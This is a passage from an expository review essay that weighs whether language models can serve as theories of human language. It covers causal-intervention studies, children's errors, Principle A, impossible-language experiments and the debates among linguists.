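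A causal intervention is a more direct test. Researchers change part of a model's internal state and see whether the output changes as they predicted. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses this method to test whether models handle related constructions by the same means. The constructions all have a phrase away from its usual position. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the sentence can end with a gap where the object would usually go. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Linguists find the same kind of gap in "It was the boy that the man liked" and in the five other constructions in the study.

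A model represents each word in its context as a long list of numbers, called a vector. The researchers took a vector **s** from a sentence with a gap and a vector **b** from a matching sentence without one. They then replaced **b** with

**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**,

where **a** is a direction of length 1, and **s**·**a** and **b**·**a** measure how far each vector extends in that direction. This gives **b** the same value as **s** along **a** and leaves the rest of it alone. An algorithm searched for the direction that best made the model treat a sentence without a gap as if it had one, so that it expected a full stop after "I know that the man liked". The model's own parameters stayed fixed.

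Next, they took a direction found with some constructions and tried it on another. If the model handled each construction separately, the swap should have little effect on a new one. They tested three models from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using 400 sentences from each construction. For comparison, they tried the swap on subject-verb agreement, and on sentences where the choice between a full stop and "him" depended instead on whether the verb takes an object.

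The swap affected new gap constructions significantly more than either comparison task. This held at every position tested in one-clause sentences and at nearly every position in longer ones, and the three models gave similar results. Relative clauses and embedded questions showed less sharing, and sharing was stronger when the displaced phrases both referred to people or both referred to things. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) adds that the shared mechanism tended to come from common constructions such as questions, while rare ones such as "The bagel, I liked" relied on it. The mechanism also did not seem to carry over between one-clause and two-clause sentences, although English speakers link "who" to its gap in both.

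Even so, we would not expect this pattern if models were using unrelated tricks for particular words. Kodner and colleagues wrote that it was reasonable to think models were "cheating" on grammar tests until someone proved otherwise, but that presumption now looks weak for these constructions.

### Do models work like people?

The Pythia models could use one mechanism for seven constructions, and people could still use a different one. Kodner and colleagues doubt that the mechanism is the same, for three reasons. Neural networks need far more data than people do. They also learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Neuroscientists generally consider this biologically implausible. Finally, a language model has a context window, a stretch of recent text that it can consult word for word. GPT-3's was about 2,000 tokens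 long, and nobody remembers exactly the last 2,000 words they heard.

Backpropagation mainly affects how a network learns, and two learners could learn the same grammar in different ways. The context window is a difference in how models and people use language. On this difference, Futrell and Mahowald cite research that finds close parallels between how transformers process agreement and an existing theory of how people retrieve earlier words from memory.

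Errors are useful evidence because two mechanisms that give the same right answers may go wrong in different ways. According to Kodner and colleagues, studies of English, German and Spanish find that children give irregular verbs a regular ending, as in "feeled" for "felt", in 5 to 10% of productions. Extending an irregular pattern, as in "wang" for "winged", is far rarer, at 0.2% in English, 0.01% in Spanish and under 1% for German participles. Children's accuracy may also fall temporarily when they discover a rule and start to overuse it.

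The neural networks tested by 2023 did not show this asymmetry between the two kinds of error. Their accuracy also did not fall temporarily where it should have, and they depended too much on how frequent each pattern was. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues add that one network learned the "-ed" rule from more than 3,000 verbs, whereas children learn it by about age three, when they know around 300.

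This is better evidence than anything in BLiMP that neural networks differ from children, and it doesn't depend on an analogy. But much of it comes from networks trained specifically to inflect words, so it may not apply to large language models. Kodner and colleagues suspect a weakness in neural networks as a class, because decades of redesign had not fixed the problem, but they allow that a new design might.

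Futrell and Mahowald think there is a general reason to expect similar mechanisms in language models and humans. The more constraints a problem imposes, the fewer solutions it is likely to have, so systems that solve a hard problem should tend to resemble each other. Their precedent is vision, where engineers trained networks to recognise objects and neuroscientists found that the networks' successive layers corresponded to stages of visual processing in the primate brain.

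Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, replies that language is hard partly because it consists of very different subproblems. He also points to clear exceptions in biology, such as sharks and dolphins, which face similar problems in catching prey but solve them differently. Sharks sense electric fields, while dolphins use echolocation. He then imagines aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become brilliant conversationalists and let scientists probe their brains, and he asks why anyone would expect those brains to work like ours.

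Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal from sharks. That is a good reason to study language models, but it does not rebut the point about the clocks. Futrell and Mahowald agree that researchers have to demonstrate convergence case by case.

### Understanding

Kodner and colleagues also quote the philosopher John Searle, who wrote in 1980 that any "intentionality" computers seem to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use them. His best-known thought experiment describes a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, so that people outside think he understands. Kodner and colleagues use Searle to warn that people easily see minds in machines, but their next argument, about mechanisms, doesn't depend on his view.

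That is wise, because Searle's argument is hard to apply only to machines. Mendívil-Giró, who thinks ChatGPT understands nothing it writes, acknowledges that a Chinese speaker's brain cells also pass around information they don't comprehend. If the speaker still understands Chinese, then we can't tell whether a whole machine understands from the fact that its parts don't.

In early 2023 Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to imitate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and one result was "blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly". Kodner and colleagues object that this is unusual but meaningful, since a unicorn can be both blue and glittery, while nothing can be both colourless and green. In all of Piantadosi's examples they found only one possible clash of meaning, "clouds dream". The sentences also copied Chomsky's pattern of two adjectives, a noun, a verb and an adverb, with a colour first and usually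 a word for shininess second. They concluded that ChatGPT was relying on frequency and did not distinguish what is rare from what makes no sense. Piantadosi had noticed that ChatGPT tended not to write complete nonsense, and suggested that there was little nonsense in its training data.

The criticism of the examples is fair, but it shows little about whether the model could separate grammar from meaning. Writing good nonsense on request is a different skill from recognising that a nonsensical sentence is grammatical. Most language models do give Chomsky's sentence a higher probability than the same words in reverse order.

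The ChatGPT of early 2023 is also out of date. In Mendívil-Giró's collection, Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Elliot Murphy show that ChatGPT did not consistently detect agreement errors in October 2023, and note that newer versions got the same example right in July 2025. Murphy and colleagues set models a harder problem in 2025, asking them to imagine that "glart" could mean both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, and to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical.

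Futrell and Mahowald gave this problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The model gave the intended answer and added that the analysis would change if the verb arranged its subject and object like Spanish "me gusta" instead of English "please". Futrell and Mahowald say they weren't sure how to answer the question themselves. They don't recommend judging models by single prompts, and they note that a model may use different mechanisms to discuss grammar and to write ordinary sentences. But Kodner and colleagues' reading of the unicorn sentences is no longer a useful guide to what language models can do.

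A sceptic could reply that the model doesn't reach its answer the way a linguist would. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to deny that a model is competent merely because its strategy isn't human. This criticism applies to anyone who uses the two clocks to argue that a model has no grammar at all, but not to Kodner and colleagues' central argument, which is about whether models explain how people work.

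## Can a language model be a theory of language?

Piantadosi holds that a trained language model is a theory of language, and a better one than any that generative linguists have produced. Kodner and colleagues call this a category error. They see a theory as our understanding of a mechanism, and a model that predicts text well as at most a tool for reaching that understanding.

### Three analogies from physics

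Kodner and colleagues compare language models to Ptolemy's astronomy and linguistic theory to Copernicus's. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had each planet travel on a small circle, an epicycle, whose own centre travelled along a larger circle. By adding and tuning circles, astronomers matched the observed positions very closely. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543, and at first his predictions were worse. Kodner and colleagues ask whether astronomers would ever have found the Sun-centred system if they had settled for saying that the truth was somewhere inside Ptolemy's circles.

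The analogy shows that a wrong picture can predict well, but Sun-centred astronomy eventually made better predictions too. In 1609 Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and his tables of planetary positions were much more accurate than earlier ones. Linguists can therefore use Copernicus's example to argue that a theory needs time to catch up on prediction, but not to excuse a theory that never does.

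Some critics add that epicycles can reproduce any path, so their success is no evidence about the planets. Elliot Murphy and three co-authors, in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, make the same argument about neural networks, which can in principle approximate any function. Piantadosi answers that a simple three-layer network has that power too but predicts text badly. So researchers can still learn something from which patterns a network learns easily.

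The next analogy, Piantadosi's own, is a physicist who fits a number α to find out whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. Kodner and colleagues point out that the physicist already had both laws, in readable form, from classical mechanics, and used the fitting only to choose between them. (They describe a neural network doing the fitting, though Piantadosi's version is a single equation.) They think the comparison fails because nobody writes candidate grammars into a language model.

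Piantadosi had partly anticipated this. He rewrites his equation as

F(r, α) = (α · (r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ).

The denominator equals r² and the numerator equals α · r + (1 − α), so dividing gives α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²). The two versions make identical predictions, but in the second it is hard to see which value of α goes with which law. He thinks a neural network is like this on a vast scale. He also notes that for decades scientists have used programs to infer laws from data, so people don't always have to supply the hypotheses.

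That reply is good but incomplete. A program of that kind helps a physicist because it returns an equation she can read. If she had only the disguised equation and couldn't do the algebra, she could predict every force but not say how gravity weakens with distance. Piantadosi is right that the theory can be in the numbers, but it explains nothing until someone extracts it, as Kodner and colleagues rightly argue.

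Kodner and colleagues offer the three-body problem as a replacement analogy. No general formula gives the future positions of three bodies that attract one another, so physicists calculate them in small steps, which can be very slow. In 2020 Philip Breen and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion quickly. Kodner and colleagues say Piantadosi's reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that this network should now rival mechanics as a theory.

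It is absurd, but mainly because physicists already have the theory. Breen's network learned from motions that another program had computed using Newton's laws. No linguist has a grammar of English complete enough to generate the text that GPT-3 trained on. The analogy assumes that linguistics already has a theory comparable to mechanics, which Piantadosi denies.

### Principle A and the third noun

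What would a linguistic explanation look like? Kodner and colleagues give the example of reflexive pronouns. English speakers accept the first of these sentences and reject the others:

- I think she loves herself.
- I think she loves myself.
- I love herself.

Principle A, which Chomsky proposed in 1981, covers all three sentences. A reflexive must refer to the same person or thing as another noun in its sentence, and that noun must be the hierarchically closest eligible one. In the first sentence this is "she", which matches "herself" in person, number and gender. In the second, "myself" would have to refer to "I", but "she" is closer. In the third, "herself" has nothing to refer to.

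"Hierarchically closest" differs from closest in the string. In "The mother of the boys admires herself", the nearest noun to the reflexive is "boys", but "herself" goes with the whole phrase "the mother of the boys". The verb is singular for the same reason. So hierarchy, locality and features such as number help to account for both reflexives and verb agreement, which look like separate facts. A language model may give "I think she loves myself" a low probability, but a linguist can't tell from that probability why the sentence is bad.

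Someone could still call Principle A a compact description and ask why people have it. Linguists have also had to revise or supplement it to account for languages other than English. The Mandarin reflexive "ziji", for example, can refer to the subject of a higher clause, so "Zhang thinks Li loves self" can mean that Li loves Zhang. Kodner and colleagues would count these changes in the principle's favour, since they expect theories to change with new evidence, and a principle has to be explicit before anyone can find where it is wrong.

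They also predict that if agreement depends on structure, no language will make its verbs agree with whichever noun comes third in the sentence. One counterexample would refute this prediction, but it is an easy one to make. Many sentences have fewer than three nouns, so the rule would be awkward to use, and even a linguist who rejected Universal Grammar would expect speakers to avoid it. The prediction therefore distinguishes generative theory from having no theory, but not from rival theories.

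Kodner and colleagues also argue that testing language models requires linguistic theory, because testers need it to know what to look for. Futrell and Mahowald agree that they could not have run their own experiments without linguistics. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Gary Lupyan objects that judging models by how well they fit a particular theory is "self-serving and unscientific".

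These claims are compatible. A tester has to know that "I think she loves myself" is ungrammatical, but English speakers know that without having heard of Principle A. Theory matters more in choosing the controls, such as putting "boys" between "mother" and "herself" to catch a model that just matches "herself" to the nearest noun. Linguistics is therefore indispensable to testing, but that doesn't show that Chomsky's account of the contrast is right.

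### Which languages are possible?

A theory of human language should also specify which languages people could not have. In a letter that Piantadosi quotes, Chomsky compares language models to a theory of physics consisting of the words "Anything goes", which would accommodate every law of nature and every impossible one. He and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Kodner and colleagues say more cautiously that the models do little to explain why some patterns turn up across languages and others don't.

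Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), including Futrell and Mahowald, tested Chomsky's version in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered the BabyLM training text to make twelve impossible languages and three controls close to English, then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each. The table shows what some of the rules do to "They clean his very messy bookshelf". The examples show whole words being moved, but most of the rules used in the study moved tokens and could split "bookshelf".

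| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Control: put a plural marker P right after the verb | They clean P his very messy bookshelf |
| Put the marker four words after the verb | They clean his very messy bookshelf P |
| Reorder each group of three words in the same way | his They clean bookshelf very messy |
| Insert a marker R at random and reverse what follows | They clean his R bookshelf messy very |
| Use one arbitrary order for each sentence length | messy They his bookshelf clean very |
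| Shuffle every sentence at random | a new order each time |

The main measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Models trained on the English-like controls reached low perplexities in fewer steps, across five training runs per language and samples of 10,000 test sentences. The randomly shuffled language was the hardest, followed by the languages with arbitrary orders fixed by sentence length.

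A second experiment compared the rules for placing the marker. Models trained on the control assigned lower probabilities to misplaced markers than did models that had to count. The counting models learned their rules less well, but they did learn them. A third experiment, which intervened on the models' internal states, found that the models had developed tidy, modular mechanisms even for the counting rules.

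The result for random shuffling proves little, because any learner would do worse on randomly shuffled sentences than on English. Ten different words can stand in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so choosing one at random can add up to log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8 bits of unpredictability to a sentence. The shuffles in which a sentence's length determines its new word order are better evidence. Someone who knew the rule could turn every sentence back into English, so a perfect learner would end up with the same perplexity on these languages as on English. GPT-2's difficulty with them therefore comes from the model itself.

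Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, also find this unconvincing. They argue that a separate arbitrary order for every sentence length is like many languages at once, which any theory would predict to be harder to learn than one. They emphasise that GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English, including a partly reversed one like those in their own 2020 study. In their view, even some such successes refute the claim that language models learn as people do.

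Futrell and Mahowald reply that every impossible language in the study was harder to learn than English. Their point is consistent with "almost as easily", and the two sides mostly disagree about how much a small gap matters. Futrell and Mahowald also question whether people are as limited as the argument assumes. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian.

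Tim Hunter objected more specifically in 2025 that the study never compares its impossible languages with languages whose rules depend on phrases. The control language places its marker right after the verb, which a learner can manage without knowing what a phrase is. The counting languages put the marker further away, so they may be harder to learn only because of that distance.

A fairer control would put the marker after the verb's whole object, as in "They clean his old books P on Sundays". The four-word rule gives "They clean his old books on P Sundays", which splits a phrase. The marker is about as far from the verb under either rule, but only the first depends on structure. If models learned both equally well, Chomsky's complaint would look much stronger.

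Results from other languages are also less encouraging than those from English. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compares real languages with altered versions of them in 54 cases. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in 28 cases, and chance alone would give 27. It learned the real language more easily in eight of nine cases when words were shuffled locally, but in only two of nine when whole sentences were reversed.

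This pattern makes sense if the models' learning depends mainly on related words being close together. Local shuffling changes the distances between words, while full reversal preserves them. Reversal may also be a poor example of an impossible language, since Kallini and colleagues themselves say that a fully reversed language might seem syntactically plausible.

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, would treat the failures as useful. They propose training models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, identifying the biases that produced the results, stating how those biases might correspond to human ones, and then changing the models and trying again. A model with a less perfect memory, for example, might have a stronger bias toward local patterns, as human languages seem to.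 Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on children, because raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical.

So Chomsky's claim of "equal facility" is false for GPT-2 trained on English. The weaker claim by Kodner and colleagues has also become harder to defend, because work on these models suggests that languages may keep related words together because this makes them easier for general-purpose learners to learn. But that would explain only one broad tendency. The models do not yet separate possible from impossible languages as linguists do, and Hunter's objection leaves open whether they are sensitive to phrases at all.

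### Secret models and unreadable ones

In 2023, Kodner and colleagues made the more practical complaint that the best language models were corporate products. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture or training data, and could change the model at any time, so other researchers could not reproduce results obtained with it. They compared trusting a company's account of its own model to trusting a used-car salesman. Even Llama 2, which Meta advertised as open, came with little information about its training data.

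Linguists now have better options. Futrell and Mahowald point to Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose non-profit developers have published their whole training process. In many linguistic studies, researchers train even smaller models themselves for about 36 cents' worth of electricity. The complaint still applies to evidence from commercial models, including Futrell and Mahowald's own test of Claude on the word "glart".

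Kodner and colleagues noted, however, that even when all of a model's parameter values are available, it is hard to connect them to what the model does, and harder still for larger models. Futrell and Mahowald doubt that anyone will ever find neat circuits for grammatical rules in networks or in brains.

But linguists can learn how a model handles reflexives without a complete account of the model. The intervention studies have already made some progress in explaining how models handle displaced phrases. Futrell and Mahowald consider such interventions the most promising method, but they warn that a powerful enough analytical tool can find structure that isn't there.

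They are more worried by the pessimism they see among AI researchers. The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. If language is like that too, linguists will never extract a readable theory from a network, but they may never find one for the human mind either, so the opacity of networks is little comfort to Kodner and colleagues.

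### The quarrel over the middle ground

Futrell and Mahowald want linguists to study language models without giving up linguistic theory. Heinz and Rawski consider this centrism an illusion. In their version of the story about the two friends, "Claudette is inviting Norm for dinner, and Norm is on the menu." They find it incoherent that Futrell and Mahowald call restrictive symbolic theories "dogma" but deny wanting to eliminate grammatical structure. They also say that Futrell and Mahowald invent extreme opponents, for example by attributing to Rawski and Baumont the claim that language models can learn to approximate anything, which is not in Rawski and Baumont's one-page paper.

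Futrell and Mahowald answer that they have "no interest in eating Norm". They say that language models do not replace linguistic theories, and that anyone who wants to know how people judge new sentences or how much languages differ should read the linguistics literature. They could hardly say more to reassure a theoretical linguist, so the charge of disguised extremism looks weak.

Heinz and Rawski are more convincing when they complain about what the target article leaves out. Generative linguists have used ideas from neural networks for thirty years, notably in Optimality Theory, which describes a grammar as a ranking of constraints and lets speakers violate one to satisfy another ranked higher. But this suggests that there is a middle ground after all, and that some generative linguists already occupied it.

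Heinz and Rawski also think their opponents would turn linguistics into a niche within psychology, a field they describe as troubled by failed replications and by theories that come and go without accumulating. Futrell and Mahowald say they are baffled by this and call it a "sneering dismissal" of a productive field. They point to research on displaced phrases, where studies since 2018 have repeatedly challenged and refined earlier ones. Heinz and Rawski's underlying worry is that researchers will study whatever the latest model happens to do instead of questions that a theory raises, and one productive line of research doesn't rule that out.

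Heinz and Rawski's most serious charge is that language models have revealed virtually no new phenomena and explained nothing of theoretical significance. Until that changes, they write, the models will remain "a scientific embarrassment to language scientists". The best answer in Futrell and Mahowald is that the models' biases, such as the preference for keeping mutually predictive words close together, match properties of language that linguists had not known or had not emphasised. But Futrell had already written about this particular property of natural language in 2019, so it was not discovered with language models. The models add evidence that it helps with learning. Heinz and Rawski therefore have the stronger case so far on discovery, but their claim that the models have explained nothing of theoretical significance is too strong.

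Resnik rejects Futrell and Mahowald's proposal to treat language models as "model systems". He points out that biologists choose animals for mechanisms they already know the animals share with people. They use mice to study tumours because mice share the relevant cancer pathways, and ferrets to study influenza because of their lungs. Nobody has comparable evidence for language models. He accepts calling them tools, which can, for instance, supply word probabilities for a theory of reading without resembling a reader. That description seems safer for now, and it would permit nearly all the research that Futrell and Mahowald recommend.

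Portelance and Jasbi (2025), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, go further than a truce. They argue that language models fit Chomsky's own programme. He originally defined a grammar as a device that generates all the sentences of a language and no others, and he left open what the device was made of. He then set three standards for it:

- An observationally adequate grammar produces the right sentences.
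- A descriptively adequate one also gives them the right structure. It represents "pancakes or bacon and eggs" in two ways, because a diner could mean either of two breakfasts.
- An explanatorily adequate one also shows why a child would arrive at this grammar from the language a child hears.

Portelance and Jasbi think language models have done well by the first standard but fall especially short of the third, because they need so much data. Kodner and colleagues' contrast between prediction and explanation resembles the difference between the first standard and the other two. Seen this way, the contrast describes how far the models are from meeting those two standards, but gives no reason why a model could never meet them.

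Portelance and Jasbi also distinguish untrained models from trained ones, which Piantadosi tends to conflate. An untrained model embodies assumptions about what a learner brings to any language, while a trained one is more like the grammar of a particular language, so the untrained model is the one to compare with Universal Grammar. In his later work, Chomsky tried to attribute as little as possible to Universal Grammar and as much as possible to experience and general principles of learning. Language models could show how much can be learned from experience and general principles alone, and whatever they still failed to learn would be a candidate for something inborn.

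Heinz's earlier warning about hidden biases applies here. A model may fail to learn a pattern that children find easy because its design disfavours that pattern, or it may learn a pattern because its design favours it. Subtracting what a model can learn from what a child knows therefore gives Universal Grammar only if children share the model's biases.

Portelance and Jasbi see more promise in a different kind of neural network, the grammar-induction model. It learns explicit categories and rules from a collection of sentences, with a probability for each rule. A linguist can read the result, so the complaint about opacity doesn't apply, and researchers have already used such models to study how children's grammars develop. Portelance and Jasbi suggest that the approach gets little attention because it requires expertise in both machine learning and the mathematics of formal languages, which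 Heinz has.
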